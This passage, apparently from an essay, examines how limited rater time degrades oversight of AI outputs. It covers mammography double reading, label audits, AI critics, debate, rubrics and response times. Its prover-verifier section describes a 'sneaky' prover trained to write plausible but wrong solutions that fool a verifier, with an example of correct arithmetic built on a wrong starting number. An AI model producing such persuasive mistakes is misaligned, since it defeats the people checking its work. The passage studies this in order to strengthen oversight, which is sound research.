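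Compulsory breaks are common in other fields. In a 2024 study of long mammography sessions, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that British guidance on cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screeners call for one every 20 to 30. They argue that such rules rely on laboratory studies that may not predict how people perform at work. In one airport study, some screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time, as usual, while others could choose when to stop, up to a limit of 60 minutes. Both groups caught a similar share of simulated threats, and those who chose when to stop felt more engaged. With only 22 screeners, the study could have missed a modest difference.

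In mammography, breaks seem to affect how readily experts recall women more than how well they detect cancer. Experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of sessions that followed at least eight hours without reading mammograms, and 4.7% at the start of sessions that followed any break of 20 minutes or more. The higher recall rate after a break led to more false alarms but no clear increase in cancers found, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose their own breaks.

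People who approve an AI agent's actions may become too lenient after a long run of harmless requests, and a break might make them suspicious again. This is a guess based on the same effect in mammography. A break would not help a rater who has too little time for each case.

### A second reader

In English breast screening, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton (2018), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, analysed more than 800,000 cases and found that a second reader increased the number of cancers detected and reduced recalls.

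Suppose two readers each independently spot 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 5% of healthy women. If a third reader with the same abilities settles their disagreements, together they catch 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 0.7% of healthy women. But if each reader spots only 40% of cancers, together they catch 35%, fewer than one reader would alone.

The second reading accounts for almost all of the extra time, because readers disagree about only 3.5% of women. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* gives an average reading time of about half a minute, so a second reading takes far less time than a second ten-minute check of an AI answer. Even so, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that a shortage of breast radiologists makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries.

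Double rating works badly when raters share a bias. In the earlier model of surface and substance, 81% of raters with one minute choose the polished but worse answer. Two such raters would both choose it for 66% of pairs, and those pairs would never reach arbitration. Even if a rater with ten minutes settled every disagreement, the better answer would win only 23% of the time. This procedure would take an average of about five minutes of rater time per pair, and a single rater given those five minutes would choose the better answer 48% of the time.

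A second rater also adds less if they can see the first rater's verdict. Only 16 of 46 English screening centres had systems designed to hide it. AI developers could easily hide one rater's choice from the next.

### Changing the order of cases

If readers become less alert during a batch of mammograms, two people who read it in the same order will be least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in a randomised trial of 37,688 batches, covering almost 1.2 million women. In half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order to the first.

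| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the confidence interval rules out a gain that large. Individual readers detected cancer about as often at the 40th case as at the first, so the remedy probably failed because there was no decline to prevent. The batches were short, with a median of 35 women, so the trial provides little evidence about an eight-hour shift.

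Shuffling the order of tasks can still help a developer study raters. If each rater sees the same outputs in a different order, a change in approval rates over the day can't be due to easier outputs arriving later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the opposite reading orders for the same purpose.

### Moving time to harder cases

Assigning a second reader to every case gives easy cases as much extra attention as hard ones. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system instead scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas. The control group had ordinary double reading.

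*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

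| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

So the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The last two rows imply a rise in d′ from 2.81 to 3.03, which means the AI-supported process was better at telling cancer from normal tissue, and the gain did not come only from a lower threshold for recalling women. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%.

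The AI's marks may also have helped, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from moving readings to riskier cases. It also measured the number of readings rather than the time they took. Parikh and Lexa describe a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging that found no overall time saving across the comparable studies it pooled. In November 2026, England began a larger trial of AI in breast screening, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, warns that the trial won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

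Suppose a developer has 300 rater-minutes to label 100 pairs of answers once each. In 20 misleading pairs, the more polished answer is worse in substance, as in the surface and substance model. In the other 80, the more polished answer is also better in substance. If every pair gets three minutes, raters choose correctly in 34% of the misleading pairs and in 84% of all pairs. Now suppose an automatic check flags 16 of the misleading pairs and six of the others. If flagged pairs get ten minutes and the rest get one, raters choose correctly in most of the misleading pairs (55%), while overall accuracy rises only slightly, to 86%.

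The result depends on how the check picks out misleading pairs. A program that looks for false claims or failed calculations might find them. Disagreement between hurried raters would be a poor guide, because in this model two one-minute raters disagree on only 31% of the misleading pairs. A reward model trained on their labels would learn their preference for polish, so it might assign high confidence to the pairs that need more time.

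### Many quick labels or a few slow ones?

A developer could also spend all 300 minutes on one misleading pair. The table shows how often a majority of the labels would favour the better answer, using the same invented weights.

| Time per label | Number of labels | Chance that one label is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 300 | 19% | practically zero |
| 3 minutes | 100 | 34% | under 0.1% |
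| 10 minutes | 30 | 64% | 93% |
| 20 minutes | 15 | 72% | 97% |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 73% | 88% |

With one-minute labels, the developer would almost certainly get the wrong answer, and a majority of about four to one would make it look reliable. Very long judgements also waste time, because they hardly improve each label and leave fewer labels to average. Developers rarely collect hundreds of labels on one pair, but a reward model averages over many similar pairs, so the same problem arises on a larger scale.

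Quick labels are better when the task is easy. If raters took in the substance ten times as fast, like the loan specialists in the earlier example, the majority vote of 300 one-minute labels would be right almost every time, and that of 30 ten-minute labels would be right 99% of the time. The developer could then spend most of those 300 minutes on other pairs.

Quick labels can also be better when haste adds only random error. As a rough rule, ten times as many labels make up for lower accuracy if each quick label keeps at least a third of the slow label's advantage over a coin toss. If ten-minute labels are right 80% of the time, one-minute labels need to be right about 60% of the time. In the version of the model where raters take in polish and substance at the same rate, one-minute labels are less accurate than this, and their majority is right 93% of the time, compared with 98% for ten-minute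 labels. Collecting more labels would solve this problem because the error is random, but if a shared bias makes the majority wrong, more labels make that wrong result more certain.

### Auditing labels without a time limit

A developer can find out which of these situations it is in by having new judges review a random sample of approved and rejected outputs without a time limit. These judges should be qualified, have the tools to check facts, and not know the original verdicts.

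Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts labels they kept out of its training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this can't reveal a bias shared by all the raters, because the test labels contain the same bias. The audit therefore needs judges who work under different conditions from the raters.

For outputs judged one at a time, the developer can treat the untimed verdicts as correct and calculate d′ (how well raters tell good outputs from bad ones) and c (how far they lean towards approving or rejecting) for each time budget. The developer can then see whether raters need more time or only different instructions or incentives.

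For pairs, the developer can examine the cases where the timed label disagrees with the untimed verdict:

P(disagreement) = σ(−a + b × D)

Here D is how much more polished the worse answer is, for example in length, layout or confidence. For each time budget, the developer estimates *a*, the weight raters give to correctness, and *b*, the weight they give to polish. If haste only adds noise, both weights shrink by the same proportion, as they did for the noisier rater in the first toy model. If haste also biases raters towards polish, *a* shrinks by a larger proportion than *b*.

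The developer has to assign time budgets at random so that task difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. It also has to record who made each judgement, when, and after how much other work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for drift within a session and for changes across many raters at once, after allowing for the topic, the model version and the instructions.

The main expense is the judges' time. If one output in ten is wrong, judges would need to check about 1,000 outputs to find 100 wrong ones, enough to measure a false approval rate of 40% to within about ten percentage points. At ten minutes per output, this would take 167 hours and cost $2,500 at $15 an hour, or $25,000 at $150. Auditing several time budgets would cost less if raters on each budget had judged the same outputs.

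Polish can also mislead untimed judges, so the audit may underestimate the bias. Adding outputs with known errors would help. Airports do something similar by inserting simulated threats among the images that baggage screeners see.

### Paying for time without paying for idling

A minimum time per task doesn't make raters check more carefully. With a three-minute minimum, a rater who decides after 40 seconds can spend the other 140 looking at their phone. Johnson's experiment with virtual X-rays showed that people can spend longer on a judgement without becoming more accurate. A minimum for every task would also waste time on easy outputs, so it makes more sense to set a minimum for the average time per task over a day's work.

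Raters paid per task earn less per hour when they spend longer checking an output. Hourly pay with no time limit per task removes that penalty, but it also weakens the incentive to work at all, and a vendor may respond by monitoring speed, which brings the pressure back. Evidence from patent examiners suggests that people scrutinise more when they have more time, but those examiners were salaried professionals, so it doesn't show how raters would respond to a change from task pay to hourly pay.

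A vendor can reward checking itself by planting errors in some outputs and paying raters a bonus for each one they catch. Suppose 5% of outputs contain a planted error, and three extra minutes per output raise a rater's chance of catching it from 40% to 80%. A rater on task pay who could otherwise earn $15 an hour loses 75 cents by spending those minutes. The extra checking catches one more planted error in every 50 outputs, so the bonus would have to be $37.50 per error just to cover the lost pay. A rater on hourly pay loses nothing by checking, so a much smaller bonus could be enough. The vendor would also have to penalise false alarms, or raters could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

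## Which interfaces help a rater who has little time?

Giving raters more time costs money, so developers also look for ways to help them check more in the same time. An interface can point the rater to a likely error, split the work into smaller checks, or ask for the rater's opinion before showing the AI's. Each of these can fail if a hurried rater judges the aid instead of the output.

### Pointing out possible errors

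An AI critic is a language model that reads an output and lists possible faults. It could save raters a lot of time, because confirming an error is usually quicker than finding it. In the loan example, if a critic wrote "this charges interest on money already repaid", a rater with one minute could probably confirm the error.

In the best-known early experiments, OpenAI researchers tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques from a model trained to write them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested a similar method on computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs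 as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. Neither experiment tested whether critiques help more or less when time is short.

False alarms matter because raters spend time dismissing them. In an invented example, 20 of 100 outputs contain a serious error, and a critic flags 14 of those along with 20 correct outputs. A rater needs two minutes to check each flag and judges it correctly 90% of the time. Without the critic, a rater who reads each output for one minute catches 40% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct outputs.

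| What the rater does | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 80) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every output, no critic | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Checks the flags and passes everything else | 13 | 2 | 68 |
| Checks the flags and reads everything else | 15 | 8 | 134 |
| Accepts every flag without checking | 14 | 20 | almost none |

A rater paid per task earns the most by accepting every flag. A developer who counted only the errors caught would think this was working well, even though the rater would be rejecting a quarter of the correct outputs.

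A critic may also miss the same errors as the model it criticises. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses AI criticism to choose which machine-made labels people should review. This worked better when the critic and the labeller were different models, probably because models tend to favour their own outputs.

Some recent work on critics aims to reduce the need for human judgements. *DeepCritic* (2025) presents critics as a step towards automatic supervision, arguing that human feedback will become too costly and difficult to collect. These critics might also help raters, but a developer can't tell from their accuracy alone how much time they would save.

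### When raters adopt the suggestion

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) show how much suggested labels can influence people who are free to ignore them. They hired 410 people to label quotes from community discussions, mainly about COVID-19 vaccines in New York. The annotators chose from a list of themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model.

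Five annotators labelled each quote. When annotators worked without GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose only 40% of the labels it would have suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81–87% of them. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted those labels.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators in the New York experiment spent an average of 54 seconds per quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. Part of the increase may come from answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who had help were more confident in their answers, though they did no better on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

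Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong and missing labels, was 0.47 against the labels of people working alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. A developer who tested a model against assisted labels would therefore greatly overestimate how well it agreed with independent human judgement.

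The themes were a matter of interpretation, so the change doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that people had overlooked. The annotators also weren't rushed. The researchers recommended 20 to 30 minutes for the whole task, and people took 35 on average. Raters with less time might rely on suggestions even more, but this experiment didn't test that.

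The rise in agreement is a problem for quality control in any case. If two raters see the same suggestion, they can agree just because they both accepted it. A developer could avoid this by showing the suggestion to only one of them.

### Asking for a judgement first

Cognitive forcing designs can keep people from simply accepting an AI's answer by making them think before they see it. The interface might ask for a first answer, delay the AI's advice, or show it only on request. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

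*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice and lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped. Examples and lists of important features had no clear effect, and explanations often made people accept more wrong advice. An explanation may give a hurried person another reason to agree without making the advice easier to check.

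The review also describes two measures that can show whether a design improves judgement. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. A design that just made people stubborn would raise the first measure and lower the second.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, often because researchers need that first answer to calculate these measures. Raters usually see the AI's output first, so most of this research may underestimate how readily they accept it. Participants in 20 of the experiments were also non-specialists, often doing tasks unrelated to their work.

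Answering first seems to help when time is short, as it did in the alien puzzles, though it barely improved accuracy there. But a rater with three minutes can't write a full answer first if it takes ten. A quicker version might ask the rater to write down, before seeing the outputs, one thing that a correct answer must get right. For the loan, a rater might write "the debt shrinks every month", and would then be more likely to notice what is wrong with £600. This is only a suggestion, and it would do little for raters who don't know what to look for.

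### Smaller pieces and opposing arguments

Raters can check a long output more easily if they can judge its parts separately. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), another group led by Wen used a language model to divide faulty programs into simpler pieces, each with its own job. In 177 hours of testing, non-experts who used the method solved 33.3% more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast, matching unassisted experts. The participants had to repair the programs, which takes more understanding than rejecting them, so the gain for raters could be quite different.

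Suppose an output has ten parts that each take a minute to check, and one part is wrong. A rater with three minutes can check three parts at random and has a 30% chance of reaching the error. Four such raters could check all ten parts if they divided them up. But checking more parts also produces more false alarms. If raters wrongly reject 3% of sound parts, 26% of flawless ten-part outputs will fail at least one check.

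The parts also have to include the step that went wrong. A rater asked to check only the arithmetic in the polished loan answer would pass it, because the sum is correct. Someone else would have to check whether it was the right calculation.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with reading-comprehension questions from *QuALITY*. The judges couldn't read the story, only the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

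These judges had no access to the story, which is a different limitation from having little time to read it. The hurried judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiment did have the text, and arguments helped them no more than the quoted snippets alone. They saw only single arguments with no replies, so a full debate might have helped more.

A debate also takes time to read, about four minutes for 1,000 words. Reading it would save time if the rater would otherwise have to read a 5,000-word story, but not a one-page answer. A rater with 90 seconds wouldn't finish the debate, and might side with whoever made the better opening argument.

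### Rubrics or pairwise choice?

A rubric lists what raters should check, whereas a pairwise comparison leaves that to them. *JudgmentBench*, by Yang and colleagues, compared the two methods using 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs for 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. The researchers varied the quality by prompting for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance.

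Lawyers alternated from task to task between scoring three outputs against a rubric written by legal experts and comparing the same kind of outputs in pairs. The researchers checked how often each method put the output of higher intended quality ahead, counting a tie between rubric scores as half.

| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
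| Higher-quality output came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Same, for judgements faster than the median | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| Same, for slower judgements | 70.8% | 54.4% |

Pairwise choice was faster and closer to the intended order. One reason is that the lawyers using the rubric spent much of their time on criteria that didn't separate the outputs. When the researchers compared scores on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

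The number of labels needed to settle a question is roughly inversely proportional to the square of how far their accuracy exceeds 50%. By this rule, one minute of pairwise comparison did as much to recover the intended order as about 40 minutes of rubric scoring. But this is useful only if the lawyers were responding to quality rather than length. The higher-quality outputs were nearly always longer, so someone who knew no law could have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs by always choosing the longer output.

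To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return to judge 300 altered pairs. They kept the excellent output in each pair and replaced the other with a new version, written at the same lower quality setting but longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs. After the change they chose it in 43.7%, so they usually chose the longer output of lower intended quality.

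If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance is associated with length. If the outputs were equally long, the lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time. The confidence interval runs from just under 51% to 63%, so they might have been barely better than chance or still quite good. The longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some lawyers were right to prefer them.

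The lawyers probably didn't read everything. Judging by the published differences in length, the three outputs for a typical task totalled about 5,000 words, which would take about 20 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. At the median pace, three comparisons took less than six minutes. The researchers suggested spending no more than 20 minutes on each judgement, so the lawyers chose to go faster than they had to. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise choice may be quick partly because people rely on shortcuts such as length.

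Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed least with the intended order. They chose the higher-quality output 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. Perhaps length impressed them less, or they disagreed with the researchers about what good legal work looks like. There were only seven lawyers in this group, so the difference may be due to chance.

This is strong evidence that pairwise choice takes less time, but weaker evidence that it produces better feedback. The follow-up on length collected only pairwise choices for the pairs that matter most here, those in which the worse output looks better. A rubric might have helped the lawyers by making them check specific points of law. It might also have failed, because a rater's overall impression can affect their scores on separate criteria (the halo effect).

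Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using a rubric to guide a comparison instead of producing a score. A hurried rater could answer one or two questions about the most likely serious errors, then choose between the outputs. If three-quarters of the criteria don't distinguish the outputs, a short list could keep much of the rubric's value and take much less time.

### Letting raters say they aren't sure

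An interface can help raters who run out of time by letting them abstain. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, and they skipped some tasks more than a fifth of the time and others never. The option to skip probably prevented some guesses. But raters who aren't paid for skipped tasks still have a reason to guess. Abstaining is most useful when the developer pays for it and passes the case to someone with more time.

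Raters can also report how strongly they prefer an answer. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested whether this improves a reward model. They used *MultiPref*, a collection of preference labels in which four people judged each pair of AI answers, and trained reward models to score an answer further ahead when the preference for it seemed stronger. They tried three signs of strength:

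| Sign of a strong preference | Effect on a separate test of reward models |
|---|---|
| The four raters agreed | 3.0 points better than using choices alone |
| The rater called the preference clear, not slight | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| The rater answered quickly, by their own standards | No useful improvement |

Agreement among raters worked best, but it is a poor guide if all the raters are short of time. In the model of surface and substance, four raters with one minute each would all choose the polished but worse answer 43% of the time, and would all choose the better one about 0.1% of the time. When they all chose the worse answer, the reward model would learn the mistake as an especially strong preference. Raters' confidence is also a poor guide if, as Kruglanski reports, time pressure makes people more sure of themselves.

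### What a quick answer means

Response time costs nothing to record, and people tend to answer faster when they have a clear preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the drift diffusion model to combine time with choice. With *v* again as the average rate of evidence and *a* as the threshold, the better answer's average lead in the choices, divided by the average time, gives

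(share choosing better − share choosing worse) / mean time = v / a

if time excludes the moments spent taking in the question and the random variation *s* equals 1.

Decision time is most informative when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With *a* = 1, people choose the better answer 99.8% of the time if *v* is 3 and over 99.99% if *v* is 6. A developer would need thousands of choices to tell these two cases apart. But the average decision takes half as long when *v* is 6, a difference the developer could detect with far fewer observations.

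But people also answer quickly when they lower their threshold. The table uses the patient and hasty judges from earlier and adds a patient judge who sees a larger difference between the answers.

| Judge | Chooses the better answer | Mean time | Estimated strength (v / a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, small difference (a = 2, v = 0.5) | 88% | 3.05 | 0.25 |
| Hasty, small difference (a = 1, v = 0.5) | 73% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
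| Patient, large difference (a = 2, v = 1) | 98% | 1.93 | 0.50 |

The formula gives a hasty judge the same estimated strength as a patient judge who sees twice the difference. This matters if a developer pools patient and hasty raters, or if a rater hurries only towards the end of a shift, but not if one person keeps the same threshold throughout, because that rescales all their preferences equally without changing their order. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable for crowdworkers, whose focus varies.

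Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extend this approach to the neural networks that developers use as reward models. They designed their training method so that small errors in predicting response times have little effect on the learned reward. In tests with artificial data and AI-generated images, it beat methods that used only choices. But the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times from the drift diffusion model, so the tests show only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

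Response times might also help when raters want different things. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A (*v* = 1) and 40% strongly prefer answer B (*v* = 2 in B's favour). With a threshold of 1, A wins about 54% of the choices, although the average preference favours B. The people who prefer B answer faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can use the difference in speed to recover the average preference, even with one choice from each anonymous rater.

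Echenique and colleagues' main result assumes that every rater has the same threshold. If raters chose B quickly because they were short of time, the method would count their speed as a sign of strong preference. When B is the polished answer, it would give extra weight to labels that deserve less. They tested the method on real choices, but only between money now and money later, and they note that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

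*ResponseRank* is therefore the most relevant test with real raters of AI answers, and its result was poor. The method compared each rater's response times only with that rater's other times, which removes differences between generally fast and slow raters. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it failed because raters also had to give reasons and answer further questions, which obscured how long the choice itself took. Answer length would also affect response times, since a rater may need minutes to compare two long answers even when the preference is clear. A strict timer would make response times even less useful, because many raters would choose just before the deadline.

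For now, response times are more useful for finding labels to check than for measuring how strong a preference is. A rater who compares two 500-word answers in 20 seconds can't have read both. The choice may still be right, but a developer could have someone with more time check a sample of these comparisons before training on the rest.

### Which designs have worked against the clock?

The list below ranks designs by how strong the evidence is that they help people who are short of time. A lower-ranked design may prove more useful once someone tests it under a time limit.

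| Rank | Design | Evidence | Was time short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted passages for each answer | More accurate choices between a right and a wrong answer | Yes, 90 seconds |
| 2 | A first judgement before the AI's | Fewer bad recommendations accepted, little change in accuracy | Yes, but people could overrun the 60-second timer |
| 3 | Splitting the output into parts | More programs repaired, in much less time | Speed measured, no comparison of deadlines |
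| 4 | AI critiques | More errors found, with some false alarms | No comparison of deadlines |
| 5 | Pairwise choice instead of a rubric | Less than half the time, but strongly linked to length | No, though many lawyers worked fast |
| 6 | Debate | Large gain for people who couldn't read the source | Tested lack of access, not lack of time |
| 7 | Stated confidence and response time | Little or no gain with real raters of AI answers | No comparison of deadlines |
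| 8 | Suggested labels | No time saved, and labels moved towards the AI's | No |

Quoted passages come first partly because the experiment that tested them closely resembled a rater's job. However, people wrote the arguments and picked the passages in that experiment, and a model trained to win approval may quote more selectively. A developer would need to show passages for both answers and let the rater open the surrounding text.

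## Can outputs be made easier to check without making them worse?

A developer who can't give raters more time can instead train the model to write outputs that take less time to check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this with school mathematics problems. People given 45 seconds per solution judged this model's solutions more accurately than those of a model trained only to get the right answer, but it solved fewer problems than the other model. Later work has tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another explain the solution.

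### Right answers that are hard to check

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward that depended only on the final answer. A program compared each answer with the known one, so raters' preferences could not influence the training. The model became much better at solving the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible.

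Contractors then judged whether solutions were correct, with a strict limit of 45 seconds and no calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the model had written them before this training, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports nearly twice as many errors. Their performance fell most on problems that the model solved only some of the time, where checking is most useful.

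Wen and colleagues also found that programs became less readable after RLHF, but their reward imitated a person's shallow check. In this case, nobody had rewarded the model for convincing anyone. Outputs can become hard to check just because the reward doesn't measure clarity.

### A game between provers and a verifier

To reward clarity, Kirchner and colleagues needed a way to measure it. They used a small model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a person, and it gave each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions, and the prompt assigned it either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. Completeness means that every solution from the helpful prover is correct and has *v* = 1, and soundness means that every incorrect solution has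 *v* = 0. Without soundness, a verifier that accepted everything would pass. The researchers trained the models towards both conditions through a game with several rounds, each with two phases.

1. The verifier saw right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learned to score the right ones higher, much as a reward model does. The solutions came from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
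2. The provers wrote new solutions for the verifier to score. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average for that problem and role. The reward was then

V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suits the role

−V′ if V′ > 0 and it doesn't

−1 if V′ ≤ 0

The helpful prover's role was to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's was to write incorrect ones. The second phase ended when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions convinced the verifier as much as the helpful prover's correct ones. The verifier's next training phase included those incorrect solutions, so the same trick no longer worked.

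In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is correct but starts from the wrong number, like the polished loan answer that takes 6% of the full £10,000.

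A verifier much smaller than the prover made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were often right but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier. The helpful and sneaky solutions then developed different styles, and they suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. A hurried rater who judges an answer by its layout makes a similar error.

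### What the contractors could check in 45 seconds

In the main trial, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions from different stages of training. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and worked for at most four hours, which limited the effects of practice and fatigue. The researchers removed four people whose judgements were no better than chance. The contractors' pay depended on completing tasks, as it does for many raters, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly.

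Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and needed less time to label them correctly. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the new model solved many more problems. The game therefore prevented most of the loss in checkability that training for correctness alone had caused, but it didn't make solutions easier to check than they were at the start.

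The trial doesn't show how much rater time this saves, because every contractor had 45 seconds. With five minutes, they might have been able to check the solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten contractors judged them with a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot was flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired. Learning would probably have hidden part of a real decline, but tiredness could have lowered accuracy even if the solutions had become no subtler. The main trial shows that people can catch a helpful model's ordinary mistakes, but it didn't include sneaky solutions, so it doesn't show that they can catch deliberate deception.

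### The legibility tax

The helpful prover ended up less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover kept about half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

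The reward helps explain the loss in accuracy. A correct solution that the verifier found unconvincing earned −1, so the model had a reason to avoid methods that worked but that the verifier couldn't follow. The model also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. The same model was also trained to give wrong answers in its other role, which may have made it less accurate as the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues accept that their measurement may overstate the loss.

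"Legible but worse" outputs can therefore have two causes. Raters may reward wrong answers that look good, so they approve a larger share of the wrong outputs. Or a developer may accept a less accurate model so that people can catch more of its mistakes, in which case raters should approve a smaller share. A developer can't tell which happened from the model's accuracy alone, but could find out by auditing the share of wrong outputs that raters approve.

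Whether the loss of accuracy is worth it depends on how much better people become at checking the solutions. Suppose they misjudge 30% of the more accurate model's right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. The table compares this with two invented error rates for the checkable model, using Kim and Lee's figures for both models' accuracy.

| Per 100 solutions | Right and approved | Wrong and approved | Wrong among approved |
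|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, people misjudge 30% | 56 | 6 | 10% |
| 60% accurate, people misjudge 15% | 51 | 6 | 11% |
| 60% accurate, people misjudge 5% | 57 | 2 | 3% |

Halving the checkers' error rate isn't quite enough to make up for the lost accuracy, because the checkable model produces twice as many wrong solutions to catch. At a 5% error rate, users get slightly more right answers and only a third as many wrong ones. The lost accuracy is also easier to justify when the developer is collecting training labels, because the second row has 15 wrong labels per 100 instead of 30, and these labels will affect every later answer. The developer can still use the more accurate model for tasks where nobody needs to check the answer.

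Other experiments suggest that the tax isn't inevitable. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway and added a reward if a smaller model could continue it to the right answer. Accuracy was slightly higher than with a reward for correctness alone, at 77.0% against 76.2% on one set of mathematics problems and 92.0% against 89.4% on another. But this method has no sneaky prover, so it doesn't train against persuasive mistakes. A person may also be unable to check reasoning that another model can continue.

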